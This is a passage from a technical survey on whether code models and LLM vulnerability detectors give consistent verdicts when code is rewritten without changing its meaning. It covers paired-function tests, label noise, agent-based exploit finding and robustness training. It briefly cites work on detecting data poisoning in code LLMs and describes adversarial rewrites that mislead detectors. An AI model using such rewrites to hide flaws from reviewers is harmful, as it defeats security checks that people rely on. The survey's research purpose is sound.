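F1 = 2pn / (2pn + pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + 2p).

A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p can match GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.67 by flagging everything. Given pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, it flags only the vulnerable one in p(1 − p) of the pairs, on average, and only the fixed one in the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the second share from the first, which gives an average of zero for any such detector. The difference is 21.7 percentage points for Grok 4.3 and 9.2 for GPT-5.2, and for 37 of the 68 models it is too small to distinguish from zero.

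However, 64 of the 68 models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent guessing would. Their verdicts depend mostly on the text that the two functions share, so these detectors are nearly invariant to the one edit that should change their answer.

The models' hidden states contain more information about vulnerabilities than their answers do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe on the hidden states of six open models, using pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version that were similar in length. The probe scored the vulnerable function higher in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies and 50% to 57% for the models' own verdicts. Similarly, the earlier finding on code clones was that hidden states identify them better than the models' answers do. But the probe's scores track the code that patches add,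 so it may have learned that the version with an extra check is usually the safe one. That wouldn't help with `sum`, because its repair adds no code.

### Training on the wrong contrast

Fine-tuning a model on known vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily teach it what makes code vulnerable. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with the same vulnerable functions. The first pairs these functions with their patched versions, and the second pairs them with unrelated safe functions. They trained each model either on verdicts alone or on verdicts with explanations written by a stronger model that was given the correct answer.

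The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The gap is the share of vulnerable functions the model flags minus the share of safe functions it flags, so a detector that ignores its input has a gap of zero.

| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in test | Explanations | Flags vulnerable | Flags safe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | unrelated | no | 84.4% | 22.8% | 61.6 |
| unrelated | patched | no | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 |
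| patched | patched | no | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 |
| unrelated | unrelated | yes | 61.2% | 26.7% | 34.5 |
| unrelated | patched | yes | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.7 |
| patched | patched | yes | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 |

The model flags 94.4% of the patched functions in the second row, even though its results in the first row make it look like a useful detector. The other four models flag between 94% and 95% of the patched functions. Huang and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" because the model has learned what kind of code tends to contain flaws, and the patched version is still that kind of code.

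The second row may exaggerate the effect. Both test sets draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions, but the model flagged 84.4% of them in one test and 97.5% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, the model would have trained on most of the vulnerable functions in the second test. It could then have recognised them, along with their nearly identical patched versions. This problem doesn't affect the third row, where the gap is still only 9.9 points.

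Explanations lowered the false alarm rate on patched functions from 94.4% to 59.7%, mostly because the model flagged fewer functions overall. It also flagged far fewer vulnerable functions, so the gap in flag rates between vulnerable and patched functions hardly changed.

Huang and colleagues also applied seven harmless rewrites to the test functions, such as renaming parameters and inserting dead code, comments or spaces. The models trained without explanations lost between 3.86 and 7.21 points of F1, while those trained with explanations mostly lost no more than 1.12. This stability is evidence of robustness on unrelated safe functions, where these models do much better than guessing. It means little on patched pairs, because a model close to guessing can change many answers while its F1 stays the same.

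Larger patches were easier to recognise. The researchers sorted the pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines shared text, syntax and data flow. Qwen3-8B, trained on patched pairs without explanations, correctly classified 53.8% of the functions in the most similar pairs and 64.1% in the least similar. The flawed and repaired versions of `sum` would almost certainly be in the most similar group. For individual functions the relationship is weak, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.07. Small patches are also harder for people to spot.

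### Verdicts on rewritten functions

The largest of these rewriting experiments comes from Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*. They compared 18 models and then applied four rewrites to a PrimeVul test set of 23,144 functions, using a selection of the models:

- negating a condition and exchanging its two branches
- splitting a compound condition into separate ones
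- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- reversing a comparison, so that `i <= n` becomes `n >= i`

Changing one place in a function at a time produced 48,182 rewritten functions. Most models were less accurate on them. On average, negating conditions lowered accuracy by 15.8% and splitting conditions lowered it by 1.3%, with the other two rewrites in between.

This design produces one variant per comparison, so the rewritten set overrepresents long, branching functions and omits functions without comparisons. If the long, branching functions are harder to judge, part of the measured performance loss comes from the mix of functions rather than the rewriting.

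The small model UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average, although it had the largest embedding shifts of the 14 models that Sun and colleagues measured. These results are compatible because a classifier's prediction depends on certain directions in the embedding, and a rewrite can move the embedding a long way in other directions without changing the prediction. Fine-tuning may also have changed how UniXcoder represents code. Li and colleagues attribute the small loss to UniXcoder's original training, which included a contrastive task.

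PDBERT, another small model, was trained on code with line breaks, and its performance fell by about 6.9% when the researchers removed them. Replacing all variable names and strings with placeholders lowered the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on vulnerable and on safe functions, by only about one point. With placeholders, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws.

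Rewriting the code makes these detectors somewhat worse, but they would be hard to use even if it had no effect on them. PDBERT, the best of the small models, correctly identified 79.8% of the vulnerable functions and 76.8% of the safe ones. But only 694 of the 23,144 functions were vulnerable, so more than 90% of the functions it flagged were safe.

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models' accuracy on the original code and their robustness to edits "show little correlation". It reviews 149 papers and reports new experiments on six large language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder. The researchers edited C and C++ functions in six ways intended to mislead a detector. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by 4.4% on average, followed by UniXcoder's at 6.1%, while Llama 4's and Gemini's changed by about 19%.

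Seven models are too few to establish much about a correlation between accuracy and robustness. The six large ones also had nearly the same F1 on the original functions, between 0.61 and 0.66, so there was little difference in accuracy to compare with robustness. UniXcoder was clearly the most accurate, at about 0.85, and the second most robust. It is safer to conclude that we can't predict how a detector will do on rewritten code from its score on ordinary code.

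### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A detector can also give the right verdict without having found the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that reads past the end of a buffer because of a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable. But it attributed the flaw to a different call and described the `strncpy` call as "good practice", so a developer who followed its report would fix the wrong line.

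To measure how common this is, Lu and colleagues gave ten models 114 real vulnerable functions and their patched versions, along with related code from the same projects. GPT-5 then compared each model's explanation with a description of the true cause that human experts had verified. The explanation was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. The experts checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements and agreed with about 95% of them.

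A second experiment tested whether models that reason correctly about a program still do so after it is rewritten. It used 100 programs from Juliet, a public collection of small test programs with known flaws. The researchers first removed comments and names that gave the answer away. Two of the researchers marked the lines that cause each flaw, and 26 kinds of rewrite changed only the other lines. In `sum`, for example, the loop condition would not change. Every rewritten program had to compile and pass a human review.

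The scores below are F1 for reasoning, in percent. Calling a vulnerable program vulnerable for the wrong reason counts as a miss. In one version of the prompt, the researchers named the type of weakness to look for.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Original, type named | Rewritten, type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
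| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Rewriting the code cut the average score by 26.7 points, half of its original value, with the plain prompt, and by 14.5 points when the prompt named the weakness. Since the faulty lines did not change, the code around them must have affected the models' answers.

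Naming the weakness type in the prompt helped most for the models whose scores rewriting had lowered the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on rewritten programs rose from 22.9 to 80.0. The model could follow the rewritten code once it knew what to look for, so much of its difficulty was in deciding which part of the program to examine. When the prompt named the type, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on rewritten programs than on the originals, and its explanations show that it recognised the inserted changes.

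The sample has only about 50 vulnerable programs, so each one accounts for about two percentage points of recall. If the original programs still contained comments and names that revealed the answer, some of the drop would come from removing those rather than from the 26 rewrites.

### Noisy labels and missing context

A low score on paired functions can come from wrong labels as well as from sensitivity to surface form. Most datasets take their labels from security fixes. If the fix changed a function, the old version is labeled vulnerable and the new one safe. But developers often change unrelated functions in the same commit. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a study that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in several datasets were inaccurate. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which covers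 227 studies, also lists duplicated functions and heavy class imbalance among the known faults of these datasets.

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect detector. If a share ε of the functions labeled "vulnerable" have no flaw, a perfect detector calls both versions in those pairs safe and is marked wrong, so it can score at most 1 − ε. The maximum is 80% if 20% of those labels are wrong, and 29% if 71% are wrong.

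Noise also makes the effect of rewriting look smaller. Let a be a detector's true accuracy and let a share ε of all labels be wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a true drop of 10 points in accuracy shows up as 6 points. Label errors don't affect the flip rate, because it only counts how often the model's verdict changes.

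The second cause is missing context. The loop in `sum` reads one element too many if `n` is the length of the array. If every caller passes the index of the last element instead, the loop is correct, and the "repair" introduces a bug by skipping that element. No model can tell which case applies from the function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection that found that many functions in these datasets are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

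Many small models read at most 512 tokens, so they may not see the whole function. Li and colleagues found that in 27% of 5,480 PrimeVul pairs, the part a model could read was the same in both versions, although the labels were opposite. Training on such pairs teaches a model nothing about the flaw. When the researchers removed lines largely unrelated to risky operations, so that more of the relevant code fitted, scores rose by 4% on average.

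Rewriting experiments separate surface sensitivity from incorrect labels and missing context. A harmless rewrite changes neither a function's label nor the amount of missing context, so neither problem can explain a changed prediction. The paired test can't separate these causes, because a model may fail it for any of them.

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) reduced both problems and still found many failures. The researchers gave a system of two agents the function and the rest of the project, so it could look up callers and definitions but not run the code. One agent listed suspicious statements, and the second investigated each of them. The researchers tested the system on 200 PrimeVul pairs and checked by hand which statements an attacker could exploit. They had to replace only four pairs whose flaw was not visible in the function, so wrong labels can explain few of the failures.

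With Claude Opus 5.5, the system got 42.0% of pairs right, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier result on this data. Across the four models tested, the system still reported a flaw in 23% to 61% of the patched functions. Some of these reports might describe real flaws, since "patched" only means that the developers fixed one problem.

The hand-checked statements help explain why models so often flag both the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. In 113 of the 200 functions, the patch leaves every exploitable statement unchanged and typically adds a check before it. To clear the patched function, a model has to work out that the new check makes the old statement safe. Making the model ignore names and layout wouldn't solve this problem of telling the two versions apart.

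### Agents that find real flaws

These results seem to conflict with what AI systems achieve in practice. Lu and colleagues note that language models can discover previously unknown flaws that traditional analysis tools miss. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* warns that attackers can use agents to find and exploit such flaws in widely used software.

Part of the answer is that the tasks differ. In the test by Cichoń and Dmitruk, GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the patched ones. It is nearly useless for telling the two apart, but it could still produce a list of suspect functions for someone else to check. An audit succeeds if it finds one real flaw, and false alarms only take time to dismiss. We also can't tell from a record of successful audits how many flaws the systems missed, or whether they would have found the same flaws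 in code written differently.

Models have also improved. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 on vulnerable code that had been altered to evade earlier detectors. GPT-4 did poorly, and the two newer models did much better. However, all the samples were vulnerable, so a model that flags nearly everything would also do well.

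An agent that can run code can use a test that is invariant to semantics-preserving transformations. If it calls `sum` on an array of exactly `n` elements under a memory checker, the checker reports the illegal read in both the original and the renamed version, and the repaired version passes. The checker is necessary because the read is undefined behaviour, so the program might otherwise appear to work. The agent can therefore confirm a flaw without a representation that treats equivalent programs alike, but it still has to read the code to decide which function to test and with what input.

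*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* measures how much this reading depends on the form of the code. Agents received a project with a known flaw and had to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The researchers scored each input by running it, so a plausible description of a flaw received no credit. They tested seven models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, in nine combinations of model and scaffold.

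| Version of the project | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original | 32.8% |
| Six rewrites from earlier robustness studies | 26.9% |
| 21 rewrites modelled on ordinary development work | 19.1% |

The scaffold strongly affected how often an agent succeeded, but had little effect on the proportion of its successes lost to the development-style rewrites. GPT-6 Sol's success rate on the original projects was 53.3%, 30.0% or 20.0%, depending on the scaffold. The rewrites cut these rates to 32.2%, 16.7% and 11.5%, a loss of about two-fifths each time.

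Changes made during real development have the same effect. The researchers took projects where an agent had found a flaw and gave the agent the versions just before and after, which still contained the flaw. Whether the agent found it often changed from one version to the next. Two consecutive versions of the networking library Mongoose behave identically and share a flaw, but the agent found it in only one of them. Someone could also deliberately rewrite code to hide a flaw from attackers or defenders.

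The average loss probably overstates the effect on an arbitrary flaw, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If success depends partly on how the code happens to be written, this selects projects whose original form suits the agent, and almost any change will look harmful. The sample also excludes flaws that the agent misses in the original but would find after a rewrite. Consistent with this explanation, success also fell when the researchers applied four of the rewrites in reverse. The experiment still shows that the form of the code matters, because the researchers reran the agents on the original projects for comparison.

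A larger budget didn't make up the difference. With $2 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original projects. With $8, its success rate on projects with six of the most harmful rewrites was still 19.8 points lower. In four-fifths of the failures that the researchers examined, the agent still had money left when it submitted an input that triggered nothing.

Repeated runs might help more than longer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original projects and 36.8% on the development-style rewrites. If ten runs were independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

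1 − (1 − 0.633)¹⁰ > 99.9% and 1 − (1 − 0.368)¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%.

If an agent's repeated runs were independent, a reliable check would make the system nearly invariant in practice, because the agent could discard every wrong attempt. But the runs aren't independent, since an agent that follows a false lead once may follow it again. The researchers repeated each task up to nine times but reported the average success, which doesn't show how often at least one run found the flaw.

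None of these studies directly measured whether running code makes an agent less dependent on the code's form. The closest comparison comes from Mahmud and colleagues, who tested repair agents that could run a project's tests. Rewriting the code lowered those agents' success rate by at most 6.7 points. But they started with a description of the bug, faced different rewrites, and used other models. A direct measurement would give the same agent the original and rewritten projects, with and without permission to run code, and compare how much rewriting lowers its performance in each case.

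## Can training teach a text-based model to be invariant?

Training can make a text-based model less sensitive to the kinds of rewrite in its training data. The benefit carries over only weakly to other kinds, and none of the methods below removes the sensitivity entirely. The two main methods are adding rewritten programs to the training data and training the model to give a program and its rewritten version similar embeddings.

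### Adding rewritten copies

The simpler recipe, data augmentation, rewrites each training program and keeps its label. If L(x, y) is the model's loss on a program x with the correct answer y, and T is a randomly chosen rewrite, training minimises

L(x, y) + L(T(x), y).

If the training data label `sum` as "vulnerable", they then label its renamed version the same way.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, compared this with adversarial training, which minimises the largest loss that any allowed rewrite can cause:

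max over T of L(T(x), y).

Searching for the worst rewrite is slow, because a new name could be any of thousands of words. The researchers therefore applied each rewrite with a blank where the name would go. They then filled the blank by calculating which word would raise the loss most. They used eight rewrites, such as renaming a variable or adding a print statement, and trained models to predict a method's name from its body. These are the F1 scores of a small text-based network on one Java dataset:

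| Training | Original programs | Worst single rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 |
| Random rewritten copies | 38.8 | 27.8 |
| Adversarial | 40.7 | 32.0 |

Adversarial training on one rewrite at a time also helped against sequences of five. On another Java dataset, such sequences cut the adversarially trained network's F1 from 37.8 to 29.7, and the ordinary network's from 32.3 to 9.8. But the sequences used the same eight rewrites used in training. The gains were smaller for a network that reads paths through the syntax tree, about 6 points on average compared with 14 for the text-based one. The researchers suspect this is because a single rewrite can change many paths at once.

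### Pulling equivalent programs together

Contrastive training needs no labels. It shows the model pairs of equivalent programs among unrelated ones and rewards it for placing the members of each pair close together. The usual loss for program i, whose partner is program p, is

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ].

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of programs i and j, and log is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over every program j in the batch except i, where a batch is the group of programs that the model processes together. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much the most similar programs dominate the sum. The loss is near zero when the partner is much closer to program i than any other program in the batch is.

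This loss wrongly treats some equivalent programs as unrelated if a function appears in the batch twice. Suppose a batch has two pairs from `sum` and one each from `max` and `reverse`. The first `sum` pair is the original and the renamed version, and the second is the version with swapped declarations and the version with a `for` loop. All four `sum` programs behave identically, but the loss for the original counts only the renamed version as its partner and treats the other two as unrelated.

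If the model were perfectly invariant, all four versions of `sum` would have the same embedding. Suppose the embeddings of `max` and `reverse` are at right angles to it, and τ is 0.1. Each of the three other versions of `sum` then adds e¹⁰, or about 22,026, to the denominator in the loss, and each of the four unrelated programs adds 1. The loss is −log(22,026/66,083), or about 1.10. If the model instead places the second pair of `sum` versions at right angles to the first, the loss falls to −log(22,026/22,032), or about 0.0003, so training pushes equivalent programs apart.

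He and colleagues avoid this by counting every version of the same function as a partner. If P(i) is the set of these versions and |P(i)| is their number, the loss becomes

ℓ(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where the outer sum runs over all p in P(i). For the original `sum`, P(i) has three members. The table compares the two losses.

| Embeddings of the four versions of `sum` | One partner | Several partners |
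|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Two pairs at right angles | 0.0003 | 6.67 |

With several partners, the invariant arrangement is now the best one. Its loss of 1.10 is almost exactly the lowest possible, because three fractions that add up to at most 1 can't all exceed a third.

How much this matters depends on how often versions of the same function appear in one batch. He et al. write that such repeats are frequent in their data because they rewrite each function in several ways. But with a million functions in seven versions each, shuffled at random, only about 3% of batches of 256 would contain a repeat. He et al. didn't train the same model with both losses, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

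Neither loss trains the model to distinguish the flawed `sum` from the repaired one, since the other programs in a batch are usually unrelated functions. Some training pairs even discourage the distinction. Two earlier methods, ContraCode and ContraBERT, sometimes delete a random line from a function and still treat the result as its partner. If the deleted line is `i++`, the loop in `sum` no longer advances, yet the loss pulls the embeddings of the original and the broken version together.

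### From ContraCode to ContraBERT

Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) present ContraCode in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*. They used compiler tools to rewrite 1.8 million JavaScript methods and trained small models on the pairs. To test the models, they collected 274 programs that solve 33 programming problems and checked whether cosine similarity could identify two programs that solve the same problem. In the harder tests, they rewrote one program of each pair 4 or 16 times and kept the version that misled the model most. The scores are AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50.

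| Training | Original | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Combining the two gave the best score on the original programs but lost most of the robustness. This fits the earlier argument about training tasks, because a model must keep track of names to fill in a hidden `total`.

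ContraCode's contrastive training also did better than plain augmentation. When the researchers instead added rewritten copies to the labelled data for predicting method names, F1 fell from 16.9 to 15.7. However, some of those copies had randomly deleted lines, so this doesn't show that semantics-preserving copies do harm. In experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, adding randomly rewritten copies raised or lowered F1 on the original programs by about a point or less.

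*ContraBERT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT further, using both hidden-token prediction and a contrastive loss. CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign rose from 62.1% to 64.2%, and both models became more robust to renaming.

### How much of the gap does training close?

He and colleagues made the most careful measurement of what contrastive training achieves. They started from four encoders, models that produce embeddings instead of text, with about 125 million parameters each: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the two ContraBERT models built from them. They used six rewrites:

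- replacing all variable names with random strings
- turning `while` loops into `for` loops
- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- turning `x++` into `x += 1`
- turning `x += 1` into `x = x + 1`
- negating the condition of an `if` statement and exchanging its branches

They continued each model's training on Java and Python functions, using the several-partner loss and hidden-token prediction. Some pairs were two copies of the same program with different tokens hidden, which are easier to match than rewritten programs. The extra training took about 80 hours per model on one H100 GPU.

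The main test was clone detection on POJ-104 and three other collections of solutions to programming problems. For each program, a model ranks the other programs by similarity. If R of them solve the same problem, the score measures how many of the top R places they fill and how early they appear, with 100 as the maximum. The researchers then applied all six rewrites, one after another, to the test programs. These are the scores for GraphCodeBERT:

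| Collection | Original, before | Rewritten, before | Original, after | Rewritten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 82.15 | 53.52 | 84.41 | 62.30 |
| Python800 | 86.06 | 65.89 | 86.73 | 73.91 |
| C++1400 | 58.76 | 30.26 | 59.23 | 33.68 |
| POJ-104 | 84.09 | 58.63 | 90.66 | 67.32 |

Before the extra training, GraphCodeBERT lost between 20 and 29 points when the code was rewritten. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. CodeSage, with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 72.43 to 25.92 on Java250.

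The extra training improved the score on rewritten programs in all 16 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 8.1 points. It recovered a median of 29.6% of the original drop, with a range of 2.9% to 49.3%.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the gain in invariance, because the models also improved on the original programs. On POJ-104, GraphCodeBERT gained 8.69 points on rewritten programs and 6.57 on original ones, so the gap between them shrank by only 2.1 points. Across the 16 combinations, the gap shrank by a median of 4.4 points.

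Results were weaker for classification, where a model identifies the problem that a program solves. Rewriting the programs cut GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on Java250 from 97.97% to 67.51%, and the extra training raised it to 71.30%. The median gain over all 16 combinations was 3.6 points, or 8.7% of the drop. CodeBERT gained much more on Python800, 19.2 points, but He and colleagues treat that result as an outlier.

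To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time, using CodeBERT. Removing the contrastive loss lowered scores on rewritten programs the most, by 2.3 to 4.5 points, and they call this loss the main source of the gains. But averaged over the four collections, training on rewritten code with hidden-token prediction alone gave slightly more than half of the gain. On Java250, for example, CodeBERT scored 51.16 on rewritten programs before the extra training, 56.12 after training with hidden-token prediction alone, and 59.27 with the full method. Part of the gain from hidden-token prediction may come from extra training of any kind, since the researchers didn't train a model further on unmodified code only.

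Removing the pairs of identical programs raised some scores and lowered others, by about a point or less. Adding English descriptions to the code raised two scores by 2.08 points and lowered the other two by less than one. The researchers trained each model only once, so such small differences could be due to chance.

The extra training included no C++, but scores on rewritten C++ programs still improved. On C++1400, the four models gained 3.4 to 5.8 points, recovering 12% to 19% of what they had lost when the programs were rewritten. He and colleagues suggest that the gains transfer because the three languages share many keywords and operators, and their loops and branches work similarly.

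Training applied the six rewrites one at a time, while the test applied all six in combination, so only the combinations were new. Clone detection is also an indirect test of invariance, because it compares solutions by different people instead of comparing each rewritten program with its original.

### Training a model to write equivalent programs

A model that generates text can instead learn to produce equivalent programs. *SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ in two stages. In the first, the model rewrites a given program and earns a reward if the new version compiles, plus a further reward if it gives the same outputs on a set of tests. Copying the input earns nothing, but small changes such as renaming are allowed. In the second stage, the model learns to edit code on request, with an extra reward for passing tests of the requested change.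 After training, it responds to a request by first writing an equivalent version of the program and then editing that version.

In one example, a user asks to run calls to several language models in parallel. A model that edits the code directly returns the answers in the order they finish instead of the program's original order. SemRep first moves the code for one call into a helper function, then runs the helper in parallel and keeps the original order.

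Li and colleagues compared SemRep with a QwQ model that received the same total amount of training, all of it on edit requests. They tested both on EditBench, a set of real edit requests, before and after changing the documentation, syntax and formatting of the code.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 50.9% | 47.2% | 23.1% |
| QwQ trained on edits | 53.7% | 50.9% | 25.0% |
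| GPT o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 11.1% |

SemRep lost slightly more accuracy than the model trained only on edits, but its flip rate was less than half as high. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 problems, on which 12 of SemRep's results flipped, compared with 27 of the other model's. That difference is probably too large to be chance, but the sample is small.

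The experiment doesn't show whether the training taught the model to recognise equivalent code or whether the model removed the unfamiliar features by writing its own version before the edit. It also doesn't test new kinds of rewrite, because the first stage rewards any equivalent version, including ones that resemble the test changes.

The reward also depends on the quality of the tests. The researchers warn that with poor tests, a model could learn to write programs that only partly match the original. Dristi and Dwyer found that ordinary test suites do miss some changes in behaviour.

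### Rewrites that training never included

To test whether a model has learned something general, Liu and colleagues left one kind of rewrite, variable renaming, out of ContraBERT's training. They then took solutions that each model had matched correctly and renamed up to eight variables in each solution. The full ContraBERT model built on CodeBERT still matched 64.9% of them correctly. The version trained without variable renaming, but with all the other changes, including renamed functions, dead code and reordered statements, matched only 29.1%. The original CodeBERT matched about 40%, so training on the other changes did not make the model more robust to renamed variables. The percentages are only roughly comparable because each model started with a different set of correctly matched programs.

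In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and rewrote the functions in ten ways, plus an eleventh that picked one of the ten at random. The detectors classified about 65.7% of the original Devign test functions correctly.

| Rewrites in the training data | Average change in accuracy on rewritten test functions |
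|---|---|
| None | −2.5 points |
| The same rewrite as in the test | −0.7 points |
| A different rewrite | −3.2 points |

Training on a rewrite other than the one tested was slightly worse than training on none. The same was true on a second dataset, VulDeePecker. Training on a mixture of nine rewrites recovered part of the lost performance on the tenth, but some of the ten are similar, such as two that add comments.

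Language models can now supply new kinds of rewrite. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent Python rewrites unlike any on a growing list, then to write a program that performs each one. For each rewrite, they generated 20 candidate programs, ran them on 1,000 examples, and kept the one that best preserved test results while misleading a clone detector. This gave 20 new rewrites, such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration".

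They then searched for the sequence of up to ten rewrites that most reduced a detector's confidence that a program and its rewritten version are equivalent. The table shows the average distance between the program and its rewritten version, from 0 (the detector is certain they are equivalent) to 1 (certain they are not). The four familiar rewrites include renaming and converting between `for` and `while` loops.

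| Detector | Four familiar rewrites, older tool | Four familiar rewrites, Auto-SPT | 20 new rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Hooda and colleagues trained CodeBERT on the four familiar rewrites, which made it more robust to those four but only slightly more robust to the new ones. They didn't train a detector on the new rewrites and test it on others, so their results don't show whether more varied training would generalise.

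The distances are also worst cases. Few programmers would write code like this, though a malware author might. The search could favour rewrites that break a program in ways its tests miss, because a detector would correctly classify such a program as different.

It may be possible to improve robustness without training on rewritten programs. *ConceptCoder* (2026) first teaches a model general concepts about code, then fine-tunes it to detect vulnerabilities. To test robustness, the researchers added misleading variable names and unused function calls to the test functions, using ones that had appeared only in training examples with the opposite label. Every model they tested did better than with ordinary fine-tuning. But even the Llama-based models, which the paper describes as highly robust, had low F1 scores, reported as above 30.

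A convincing test of general invariance would exclude a whole family of rewrites from training, such as changes to function boundaries, rather than just one member. The test rewrites would come from someone who did not design the training, or from real projects, where developers restructure code for their own reasons. The test would count flipped answers and compare the model with one given the same amount of extra training on unmodified code. It would also include small edits that change behaviour, like the repair of `sum`. None of these studies combines all of this.

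Outsiders can't exclude a rewrite from a large commercial model's training data and often can't find out what that data contained. They can still test the model on rewrites invented after its training ended, so automatic generators like Auto-SPT are useful even if their output looks strange.

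## Can invariance be guaranteed by design?

Designers can guarantee invariance, but only to rewrites they specify in advance, such as reordering independent statements or renaming local variables. The guarantee comes from the model's arithmetic or from how a tool prepares the model's input, so it doesn't depend on the training data.

### Attention that follows the dependence graph

Attention treats all token orders alike unless it is given positions, which let it respond to any reordering. SymC (Pei et al., 2024) takes a middle course by giving the attention layers the dependencies between statements but not each statement's position in the function.

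SymC's dependence graph has an edge from a statement to a later one if the later one reads or overwrites what the earlier one wrote, overwrites what the earlier one read, or runs only if the earlier one allows it. SymC turns this graph into a matrix of distances. For statements s and t, it finds their lowest common ancestor, the nearest statement on which both depend, and counts the edges on the longest path from there to s. A statement counts as its own ancestor. The conference slides by Pei and colleagues show the matrix for a program of three lines, where ∞ means that two statements have no common ancestor:

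```
            x=5   y=6   z=x+y
x=5          0     ∞      0
y=6          ∞     0      0
z=x+y        1     1      0
```

Swapping the first two lines also swaps the first two rows and the first two columns of the matrix, which leaves it unchanged. An automorphism is a permutation of the statements that maps every edge of the graph onto an edge.

SymC adds the distance matrix D to the attention scores S, with every token using the distances of its statement:

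Y = softmax(S + D)V.

(The model computes attention several times in parallel. Half of these computations use the distance to s and half use the distance to t.)

Now reorder the statements with a permutation matrix P. As in the earlier derivation, S becomes PSPᵀ and V becomes PV. If the distances move with their statements, D becomes PDPᵀ, and the new output is

Y′ = softmax(PSPᵀ + PDPᵀ)PV = P softmax(S + D)PᵀPV = PY.

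So each token keeps its vector, and the layer is equivariant. The first layer's input vectors must also be independent of statement order, so SymC restarts its position numbers at the beginning of each statement. Averaging the final vectors then gives an invariant result.

For `sum`, these are the longest paths from each declaration to the later statements:

| Statement | From `total = 0` | From `i = 0` |
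|---|---|---|
| `i <= n` | no path | 1 |
| `total += a[i]` | 1 | 2 |
| `i++` | 2 | 3 |
| `return total` | 2 | 3 |

Swapping the declarations swaps these two columns and the matching rows. The new matrix is therefore PDPᵀ, and the embedding of `sum` doesn't change.

This swap isn't an automorphism, because `total = 0` has an edge to `return total` and `i = 0` does not. The proof by Pei and colleagues assumes the matrix stays the same, as it does in the three-line program. The derivation above also covers `sum`, because SymC builds a new graph for the reordered text.

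Moving `i++` before `total += a[i]` breaks the function. The distance from `i = 0` to `total += a[i]` rises from 2 to 3, and the distance from `i = 0` to `i++` falls from 3 to 2. The new matrix is not PDPᵀ, so the equality no longer holds and the model can learn to give the broken function a different answer.

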